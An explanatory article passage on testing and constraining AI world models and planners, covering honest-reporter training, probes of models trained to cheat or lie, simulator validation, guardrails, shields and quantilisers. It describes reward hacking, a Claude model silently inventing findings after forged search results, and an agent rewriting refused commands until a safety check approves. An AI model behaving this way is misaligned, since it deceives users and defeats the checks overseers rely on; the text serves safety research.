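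They also tested the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests. However, many of these words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect what the model had read rather than what it was going to do.

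### Why is an honest reporter hard to train?

Christiano and colleagues, who imagined a vault with a camera that a thief could fool, wanted to train a *reporter*, a network that answers questions about what another network has calculated. Suppose engineers train one to read the warehouse model's latent state and answer "Is the crate in the bay?" People watch the predicted video and supply the correct answers for training. An honest reporter would use whatever the model has calculated about the crate, but another kind would predict what a person watching the video would answer.

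| Predicted scene | Honest reporter | Reporter that imitates a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the crate | Yes | Yes |
| The robot drops the crate in plain view | No | No |
| The robot holds a printed photograph over the lens | No | Yes |

If the training examples contain only scenes that people judge correctly, both reporters match every label, and nothing in the training favours the honest one. But if the photograph misleads people into mislabelling 10 of 10,000 scenes, the imitator matches all 10,000 labels and the honest reporter misses 10, so training favours the imitator.

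Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters and checking whether answers are consistent with each other. For each remedy, they described a case in which training might still produce the imitator. For example, a very large world model might be so hard to translate that imitating a person would be simpler. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce an imitator.

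In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human judgements. They searched a language model's activations for a direction that could be used to assign probabilities to statements, requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, as a measure of truth should. Their method was slightly more accurate on average than asking the model directly. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other features satisfy the same condition. In their experiments, such methods sometimes found the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

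Alex Mallen and colleagues had better results, also in 2023, with models they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without the name, then tested them on prompts with it. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts on a standard measure of accuracy, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in training. This is encouraging because the probes often found the right answer when the model's output was wrong. However, the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves, whereas a model that plans better than any person might rely on facts that nobody can label.

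No human judgements go into making the Jacobian lens, so it avoids one cause of the problem. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received forged search results, ignored them and invented different findings in its reply. The reply did not mention the forgeries, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. However, a list of words doesn't show what is fake, and the lens can miss an idea that has no single word in the model's vocabulary.

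No method can yet list all the futures a deployed agent is comparing, find the objective that ranks them, and show that nothing important is missing. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use it. They do not claim that monitoring it would make a model safe. The experiments on robots and games mostly involve small systems whose true state is available for comparison. A warehouse has no such record of everything that matters, so engineers with a good probe for the worker would still have to think of other hazards themselves.

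## How can a combined system be tested before it is trusted?

Even when engineers can't read a system's plans and objective from its activations, they can test what it does. The hard part is choosing tests that cover the decisions the system will make. Wang and colleagues recommend testing one specific claim at a time instead of looking for an overall safety score. One of their examples is the claim that, on unfamiliar city routes, a model makes calibrated forecasts of where pedestrians will be over the next three seconds. (Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time.) Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that a planner using the forecasts will keep clear of pedestrians.

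Developers can run tests in roughly this order, from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on recorded data | The model is accurate in situations like those in the recordings | Plans that nobody recorded |
| Prediction on the plans the optimiser prefers | The model ranks those plans correctly | Safe plans that the optimiser never proposed |
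| Deliberate search for plans whose imagined and real results differ | This search found no serious fault | Faults that a longer or different search would find |
| Closed-loop test | The whole system copes with the results of its own actions | Differences between the test environment and the real one |
| Limited real trials | The system works in the conditions of the trials | Rare events and later changes |

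### How one error leads to a collision

The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, which draws on 163 works, helps explain why one test isn't enough. It divides a combined system's operation into six stages and follows errors from one to the next. In its hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, plans a path through it and has too little time to stop. In the warehouse, the obstacle could be the worker under the canopy.

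| Stage | What happens | Record an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | The camera photographs her walking under the canopy | The photographs |
| State and memory | The latent state loses track of her | A probe's estimate of her position |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts an empty aisle | The rollout |
| Evaluation and planning | The aisle gets the highest score and passes the guardrail | The scores of all the candidate plans |
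| Action and control | She steps out, and the command to brake arrives too late | The time of each command |
| Feedback and update | Staff record the cause as a slipping wheel, so retraining doesn't correct the fault | The original logs |

The survey attributes a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant error occurs. This collision therefore counts as a memory failure, although late braking contributed to it. If the model had predicted the worker's position and the planner had not used that prediction, the same collision would count as a planning failure. Investigators can't distinguish these cases by looking only at the collision.

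Wang and colleagues found little evidence that traces an error through to harm. Studies of models often report accuracy without showing which prediction changed a plan, and tests of behaviour count collisions without recording the model's latent state. Few experiments measure both a model's confidence about dangerous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. None of the evaluation methods they examined uses a single definition of a hazard to cover the internal state, the ranking of alternatives, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update. Some of this evidence may exist elsewhere, since they don't claim to have included every relevant paper.

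### Testing the plans that the optimiser prefers

It is sensible to test on recorded data first, because a model that fails there needs no further testing. Developers should test on whole routes or buildings kept out of the training data, since neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical. They should also report errors just before contact separately, because a small average error can hide a catastrophic one there. But a recording shows only what followed the action somebody took, and because of objective mismatch, even an excellent score is a poor guide to how well a planner will perform.

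To test the planner's choices directly, Wang and colleagues recommend running the same set of candidate plans, from the same starting state, in the world model and in an independent simulator or controlled test site. If τ̂ is the plan the world model prefers, τ* is the best feasible plan in the independent test, and U is a plan's score in that test, the loss from trusting the model is

selection regret = U(τ*) − U(τ̂).

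Suppose the warehouse model predicts 2 points for the wide aisle, 2.8 for the narrow gap and 1 for the ramp. In trials behind barriers, the routes earn 2, 0 and 1.2. The planner picks the gap because it has the highest predicted score, so the regret is 2 − 0 = 2 points.

This method is a recommendation, not yet an established standard, although Liu and colleagues did something similar when they carried out all eight plans at each moment in their maze. Testers should also record how often a known safe plan appears among the candidates, because accurate scoring can't help if every candidate is dangerous.

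Testers can also search for the model's mistakes by using an optimiser to find the plan whose scores in the world model and a trusted simulator differ most. A large difference proves that the model has a fault, but a small one may only mean that the search was too short.

Testers can also vary the scene. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed an object's position, orientation or size in small steps in a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring settings between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured the changes again with fresh runs. They then ran the same policies on these pairs in seven world models, which gave 420 comparisons. The world model understated the change in 95.2 per cent of them.

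In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A developer who relied on any of them would have thought the policy much more robust than it was.

### Closed-loop tests inside a video generator

In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it sees next. If a policy knocks a cup sideways, for example, it has to deal with the cup in its new position. Such tests can reveal late commands and failed recoveries, which tests of the model alone can't. Results should include task success as well as near misses and human interventions, because a robot that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid every collision without delivering any crates.

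Developers can run these tests in a simulator with hand-written physics, but they must model every object, and soft materials and people are hard to simulate. A video generator can start from a single set of pictures. To evaluate Gemini Robotics policies, Choromanski and colleagues trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot data so that it predicts the views from four cameras as the robot moves. In this model, they ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People then judged whether each eight-second video showed the robot succeeding.

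The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed.

The researchers also edited the starting pictures to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that handling an unfamiliar object would reduce success most and that extra toys would matter least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 means that the points lie on a straight line. The score for ranking mistakes was 0.06, meaning that the worst mistake for each condition involved an average difference of six percentage points in real success rates. These figures cover one policy in a few conditions.

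The most useful result for safety came from a search for dangerous behaviour. In one simulated scene, a user said "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way. Using a simulator this way requires less trust in it, because a few careful real trials can confirm each failure it predicts.

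The videos still contained errors. An object sometimes appeared from nowhere, and contact with small objects was difficult to simulate. Eight seconds is also too short to test most household jobs.

### Can simulated scores replace real ones?

Several teams report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator whose scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. Yin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 for the simulator trained on robot play, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that its simulator ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

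Zhang and colleagues found much weaker agreement. The best of their seven world models had a correlation of 0.597 with the conventional simulator, and two had negative correlations. Repeating the runs in the conventional simulator gave a correlation of 0.942, so chance explains little of the shortfall. Their test was probably harder, because they compared five policies within each task, and three of these were versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data. Learned simulators may be good enough to separate strong policies from weak ones, but not to choose between two similar policies for a particular task.

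The best model in that comparison also barely predicted the stage of a task at which different policies would fail, with a correlation of 0.052. In a task with blocks of different sizes, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of the reference runs. In one world model's videos, the policy failed this way in only 6 per cent of runs and failed mostly when placing the blocks, so an engineer using those videos would have tried to fix its placing instead of its grasping.

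For safety, a policy's actual failure rate usually matters more than its ranking, because the best of eight policies may still be dangerous. Simulators can underestimate or overestimate success. The Veo simulator underestimated it, whereas *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than on real robots. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points and made smaller errors on weaker ones. Developers therefore need real trials to measure each simulator's error, and a fixed correction may not remove it because the error can vary between policies.

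Self-driving companies use learned simulators for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's world model. It generates camera pictures and lidar data (distances measured by laser), and can simulate a car encountering a tornado or an elephant. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Waymo says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation. However, its announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulator matches real driving.

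The British company Wayve launched a similar model, GAIA-3, in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's claim that simulated tests closely match real driving, again without correlation figures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

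If a simulated car hits an elephant, engineers have a fault to investigate, but avoiding the elephant is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because there is very little real driving to compare with the scene. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, policymakers have no benchmark good enough to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

### When the simulator shares the system's mistakes

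A simulator is a poor test of a system that shares its blind spots. Suppose neither the warehouse robot's policy nor the simulator was trained on data showing a worker crouched behind a pallet. The policy may not recognise such a worker, and the simulator may never generate one. The robot could then complete a million simulated shifts without a collision and still hit a crouching worker on its first real shift. Choromanski and colleagues ran their first comparison in scenes that resembled the training data of both the policy and the simulator, so it could reveal little about shared blind spots. Their edited scenes were a better test of these.

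The problem is worse if the policy was trained in the same simulator that is used to test it. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to exploit the simulated "dream" environment it was trained in, so it would have passed a final test there.

Shared weights can have a similar effect. NVIDIA suggests that OmniDreams, a world model for closed-loop tests of driving policies, could also serve as the backbone of such policies. A policy and a simulator built on the same weights could then both fail to represent the same cyclists.

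Developers can reduce this circularity by using a simulator that another team built from different data, or one with hand-written physics, and by reserving some real trials that neither system has learned from. They also need a reliable way to judge the results. *RoboWorld* uses the language model GPT-4o as its judge by default, which adds another source of error. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge each video, and a human expert decided when they disagreed.

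### Using a world model to check each action

A world model can also check an action just before the system takes it. An agent might use the Qwen Team's simulator to predict what a command would do to a computer, and run the command only if the predicted result looked harmless. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies the security of this arrangement. In one of its examples, the world model bases its prediction on a setting that is common on one kind of machine but missing from the one in use, so it approves a clean-up command that deletes system files.

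In tests designed to expose weaknesses, text world models mispredicted in up to 95 per cent of cases in some categories, so this is not their error rate for everyday commands.

Imgrund and colleagues regard some of the limits as fundamental. One is that no method can predict how long every program will run. Such a method would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever finish, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this. Imgrund and colleagues also call non-determinism "rather fundamental", because a result that depends on chance or timing can differ from the prediction. They also expect any text world model to lack some knowledge of the machine it simulates, such as a recent software update.

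Such a check can still be worth having. A time limit can stop a program that runs too long, even if nobody predicted its running time. The check is most useful as an extra reason to refuse an action, because a wrong approval does harm only if people or other safeguards rely on it.

An agent that rewrites a refused command until the check approves it is in effect searching for the check's mistakes. If the check wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful commands, and its mistakes on different versions are independent, ten versions of a harmful command have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. After a few refusals, the system should stop and ask a person.

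### How much do 3,000 clean trials prove?

Even *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of how to build learned evaluators, treats real trials as the most trustworthy test, though they are slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues recommend testing in replays and simulation before moving to restricted sites, with explicit rules for when a person takes over. They also warn that seeing no failures in a small sample doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

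Suppose the warehouse robot completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If it were any higher, the trials would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a failure. When a large sample contains no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

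| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 reached its target position in all 20 trials, but that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Even if a robot is tested on 3,000 single decisions without a failure, it might still fail about once a day if it makes a thousand decisions a day.

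The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 100 trials on each of 30 floor layouts, and the layout largely determines whether the robot succeeds, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent.

A small change to the system can also weaken the bound, because a planner that seeks rare states may then reach ones that the trials hardly covered. Suppose one candidate plan in 100,000 takes a corner so fast that the crate falls off, but gets the highest score whenever it appears. During the trials, the planner compares 10 plans per decision, so it chooses the bad plan about once in 10,000 decisions. At that rate, 3,000 trials have a 74 per cent chance of including no such failure. The company then buys a faster computer and lets the planner compare 1,000 plans per decision. The robot now drops the crate about once in 100 decisions, ten times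 the rate that the trials seemed to rule out.

Trials of the whole system can put a bound on its failure rate. The bound holds as long as the system and the mix of situations stay the same, however unusual the states the planner seeks. It may not hold if another part of the system changes, even if the world model and the objective stay the same. Retraining the model, or planning further ahead than the model's safe horizon, could also make a rare state look attractive. Trials of a human driver's routes, or of randomly chosen plans, give no bound for the planner. Simulated trials give one only for failures in the simulator, whatever weight regulators attach to them.

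Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by staging a hazard. If a worker is in the aisle on one trip in 500, the robot will meet a worker only about six times in 3,000 ordinary trips. Suppose testers instead put a dummy in the aisle on 300 trips, and the robot never hits it. Its failure rate on such trips is at most about 1 in 100, so this hazard causes a collision on no more than about one ordinary trip in 50,000. Without staging the hazard, testers would need about 150,000 collision-free trips to establish the same bound. The calculation assumes that the robot treats a dummy like a person and that workers enter the aisle as often as the testers think. The company can check the second assumption against its records.

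## Can prediction be kept apart from action, or optimisation kept within bounds?

Some researchers propose building in limits on what the system can do, rather than relying on trials alone, so that its safety depends less on which situations the testers thought of. The proposals differ in which parts of the combined system they remove or restrict.

| Design | What it removes or limits | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
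|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor without goals | Any reward for the effects of its answers | Goals that training creates by accident | People can build an agent around it |
| World model without agents | Data about people and other agents | Simulated agents that influence the output | Most questions about human affairs |
| Verified action | Actions that lack a proof of safety | Harm that a written rule covers | Errors in the model or the rule |
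| Constrained planning | Plans with a high predicted cost | Harm that the model predicts | Costs that the model underestimates |
| Quantiliser | How far a search can depart from trusted behaviour | Model exploitation and reward hacking | Harm in the trusted behaviour itself |

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build AI that explains the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If X is the question, Y a possible answer and T a theory, the probability it reports is

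P(Y | X) = the sum over all theories T of P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T).

Suppose the warehouse data fit two theories about a ramp. The first, that a loaded robot climbs it safely, has a probability of 95 per cent. The second, that the robot always tips over, has a probability of 5 per cent. A planner that used only the more likely theory would predict no risk. Scientist AI would report a risk of 5 per cent, and a guardrail set at 1 per cent would block the climb.

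Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would output only probabilities. It would also start afresh with each question, with no memory for carrying a plan from one to the next.

The design also changes what the system learns from text. An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, including flattery and lies. Scientist AI's developers would record each sentence as something somebody wrote, and treat its truth as a separate unknown. If a forum post claims that the ramp is safe, the system learns only that somebody made the claim, and estimates from all the evidence whether the ramp is safe. Users could then ask the system what is true instead of what a person would say.

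One intended use is as a guardrail on other agents. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the probability that the action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of that rule, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues would first fine-tune an existing language model for this job. They would later train a system from scratch, because a model that imitates people may also imitate their goals. They also think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which would make it expensive.

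LawZero, a non-profit of which Bengio is co-president, is developing the idea. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) bases the safety case mainly on never rewarding the system during training for the real-world consequences of its answers. Developers would train on a fixed set of data and choose the version that fits the data best. They could add later events to the data for the next version, but only as further facts to explain.

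Some forecasts still affect their own outcomes. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 50 and 99 per cent were both self-fulfilling, and a forecaster that maximised its score would have picked 99 per cent, the more harmful of the two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the choice between such forecasts to code outside the predictor. The code would follow a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

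### Could training produce a dangerous predictor anyway?

The 2026 paper gives a bound on this risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

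probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that dangerous predictors make up at most C × R of each band, so they can't make up more than that overall. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 unsafe replies to each of them, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

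This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, R could be far larger. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, might cause a predictor to make all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 within some band had that belief, R would be at least 1 in 100 and the bound would be of little use.

A better argument that C is small is that training that never rewards consequences gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage over others with the same error. It could still favour them by accident, and nobody can yet calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could disprove a claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

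The argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind its guardrail, which isn't guaranteed. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many acceptable answers could add up to harm. Even an honest predictor can be badly wrong if its data contain too little about a hazard, and the theorem does not cover such harm. Christiano and colleagues' problem of the honest reporter is also only partly solved, since a network might hold information that it never reports.

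LawZero's published case is so far mathematical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that turns sentences into records, but they give no finished method for it and leave experimental tests to future work.

### Putting the agency back

A short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly querying it for what somebody should do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and adding the result to the next query. Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025, and warned that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of maximising a reward.

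They reply that a second copy of the system can check questions and answers for danger, while security measures and laws stop people from running the system without that check. They accept that technical measures alone won't be enough. This is reasonable if one company runs the system on its own computers and controls access to it. It is much weaker if somebody steals or publishes the weights, because whoever has them can leave out the check. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

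Keeping the predictor separate would still be useful. If its training works as intended, any goal in the combined system comes from the outer program, where engineers can read and change it. In a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the goal may instead be somewhere in the weights.

Even scientific research involves some search. Bengio and colleagues would have their system suggest experiments, favouring those likely to reveal most about which theory is right. An experiment that tampered with the measuring instruments might appear very informative. To exclude such plans, they would have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it models. A guardrail would also check each experiment for danger.

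Questions with improbable premises are another difficulty. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. If X is very unlikely, small numerical errors can have a large effect. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions whose premises are too improbable, especially if a wrong answer could do harm. A planner's questions would often be rejected, since search tends to select unusual plans, and the rule would exclude some good plans along with the dangerous ones.

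### A world model without agents

A 2025 proposal for *standalone world models* would also keep agents out of the model. The worry is that a predictor may imitate a dangerous agent when it models a world that contains one. Developers would therefore train the model only on data without agents, such as physics or biology data. Such a model might be enough to design medical treatments, and a similar one for mathematics could help researchers prove theorems about AI safety.

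The model would then be unable to answer most questions about people, such as where a worker will walk, which the warehouse robot needs to predict. Critics also doubt that developers could remove every trace of agents, because people choose what to measure and record even in the natural sciences. Removing those traces might also make the model unreliable. Supporters reply that a good model would represent the world through abstractions and would not need to simulate any agent in detail. That is plausible for physics and biology but less clear for mathematics, where reasoning about theorems on agents might involve simulating them.

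### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, accepts that AI systems will act but requires a proof of safety first. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

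In the warehouse, the specification might require the robot to stay at least half a metre from any person. The planner could propose any route, and a controller would carry it out only if the verifier proved that the chance of breaking this rule was below one in a million.

The approach doesn't require anyone to trust the planner, because the proof concerns what the planner proposes, not why. Proofs are usually much harder to find than to check, so an untrusted AI could search for one for days and a small, well-tested program could check the result. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to developing such tools through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. Bengio joined the programme as scientific director in 2024.

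The most serious objection is that the proof covers the model and not the world. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, the chance of a collision during a shift of 1,000 steps is at most one in a million. As before, let δ be the model's worst error about any event at the next step. Each step can add at most δ to the difference between the model and reality, so

real chance of a collision ≤ 0.000001 + 1,000δ.

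If δ is 0.0001, the limit is about 10 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the model's errors. A better verifier would reduce only the first term. Similarly, a proof that a correctly configured sandbox was sealed would not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic.

Supporters of the approach have two good replies. First, the model can give a range of probabilities for each event instead of a single one, and the verifier can require the proof to hold for every value in the range. Second, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Both measures help with kinds of error that somebody anticipated. But a wide range makes it harder to prove that any useful action is safe, and a monitor may detect an error too late to prevent an accident.

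The specification can also be wrong. A rule that the robot must stay half a metre from people doesn't stop it from pushing a shelf onto someone. Verified action probably suits chemical plants and power grids better than general-purpose agents, because engineers in those fields already have tested equations and a fairly complete list of what can go wrong.

### Rejecting plans by predicted cost

Constrained planning relies on predicted costs instead of a proof. In 2023 Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced SafeDreamer, which adds a cost predictor to DreamerV3. Engineers set a limit on the total cost of a plan. The planner searches in rounds, as V-JEPA 2's does, but the world model predicts both the reward and the cost of each candidate plan. If enough candidates are within the limit, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted rewards among them. Otherwise it keeps the candidates with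 the lowest predicted costs.

SafeDreamer can also train a policy in imagination. The policy maximises

predicted reward − λ × predicted cost,

where λ rises as long as the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Engineers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. They do have to choose the budget, and it limits the average cost, so a single episode can still go over it.

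Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. They reported close to zero safety violations on a range of tasks, including some where the agent received only camera images. This is a strong result for a learned model. However, the agent learned what to avoid by running into hazards during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse where people work.

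A *shield* checks individual actions instead of whole plans. In the version Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2017, engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A program uses these to work out in advance which actions are safe in each situation. The shield replaces an action only if taking it would leave no sure way to avoid breaking the rule. For example, if a loaded robot needs two tiles to stop, the shield has to make it brake before it is one tile from a worker.

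Within the simplified model, such a shield guarantees that the system follows the rule, even while learning. Writing that model by hand is difficult for complicated environments, so in 2023 Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli used a learned world model instead. Their shield simulates many possible futures from the current situation and switches to a safer policy if too many of them end in a violation. It did better than other safety methods on a set of Atari games.

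More rollouts make this estimate more precise, but they don't correct errors in the model. By a standard statistical bound, 738 independent rollouts are enough to estimate a probability to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. But that is the probability of a violation in the model. If the model's latent state has lost track of the worker under the canopy, all 738 rollouts may show an empty aisle.

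Wang and colleagues classify SafeDreamer as a defence at the planning stage and shielding as a defence at the action stage. Both rely on predictions made at earlier stages, as do the guardrails in LeCun's design. Searching for high rewards makes this reliance riskier. Suppose 50 of the planner's 1,000 candidate plans are dangerous shortcuts, and the cost predictor detects 98 per cent of such plans. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one. Shortcuts save time, so the planner will probably choose one that the predictor missed.

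### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed limiting the search itself. Her *quantiliser* starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that careful human drivers would choose. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the drivers, and as q approaches 0 it behaves more like an ordinary optimiser.

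The method comes with a guarantee that is easy to derive. Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser discards every plan outside the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The plans it keeps had a total probability of q, so it multiplies their probabilities by 1/q. No plan's probability can therefore exceed p(a)/q, and

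expected harm = the sum of (quantiliser's probability of a) × c(a) ≤ the sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the drivers would. If the drivers cause an average of £0.02 of damage per delivery, the quantiliser will cause an average of no more than £2. In the earlier example, one plan in a million reached the bay fastest by ramming a shelf. A planner that always took the fastest plan would choose it every time. The quantiliser would choose it about once in 10,000 decisions, or once every ten days at a thousand decisions a day.

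The guarantee holds even if the world model is inaccurate or the objective is wrong, because these errors affect only which plans are in the top hundredth, and the bound applies whichever plans those are. It therefore covers both model exploitation and reward hacking. If a human driver would hold a printed photograph over the camera once in ten million deliveries, the quantiliser will do so at most once in 100,000, even though that plan gets the highest score.

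Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee, since it can't multiply any plan's probability by more than n. But for the same limit, the quantiliser finds better plans. With q = 0.01, its choice beats 99.5 per cent of trusted plans on average, compared with about 99 per cent for the best of 100.

The trusted distribution must already be very safe. If it has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, multiplying that chance by 100 gives a limit of 200 per cent, which rules out nothing. If the distribution comes from a learned predictor, engineers also need to know that the predictor is reliable and that it doesn't imitate a hostile agent more often than the bound allows.

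The cap applies equally to brilliant plans. If only one trusted plan in a million would solve a problem, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it on each try. This is the method's main drawback. It suits tasks that people already do fairly well, such as driving a forklift, but is much less useful for tasks no human could do.

Repeated decisions can also break the guarantee. Suppose an accident requires three unusual moves in a row. A human driver makes each move 1 per cent of the time, and so makes all three one time in a million. If a quantiliser chooses each move separately with q = 0.01, and the unusual move scores best every time, it makes all three with certainty. Applying the quantiliser to the whole sequence limits the chance to 1 in 10,000. But good long plans are rare in any trusted distribution, so the system needs more samples to find one as the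 sequence gets longer.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they more often penalise its divergence from the original model than cap it. This penalty keeps the system close to familiar behaviour whatever a world model predicts, which a penalty on model uncertainty does not do.

The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average, so it can allow a large increase in a rare event. Suppose training raises the chance of the ramming plan from one in a million to one in ten and leaves the relative chances of all other plans unchanged. The divergence is

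0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats.

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can't raise the chance of that plan above 1 in 10,000, but its divergence is larger, at ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Average divergence therefore makes the policy that rams a shelf every tenth time look closer to normal behaviour than the quantiliser.

Michael Cohen and colleagues identified a further problem in 2024. A careful predictor of human behaviour is uncertain about what people would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to many strange actions. An agent that is penalised for diverging from the predictor can therefore take a strange action with little penalty, as long as it first gets into a situation that no human has been in. Their proof concerns idealised agents, and they thought current systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found some evidence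 in an experiment with a language model that the problem matters in practice.

Also in 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a stricter penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each probability and divides by the original probability. This gives about 10,000 for the ramming plan, so the penalty would discourage the change far more strongly. They also measure which situations the system ends up in, as well as its actions, because many slight changes to a car's steering can add up to a very different journey. Their penalty worked better than the usual one in several simulated tasks, including traffic control. It still needs a trusted policy to start from, and someone has to choose its weight.

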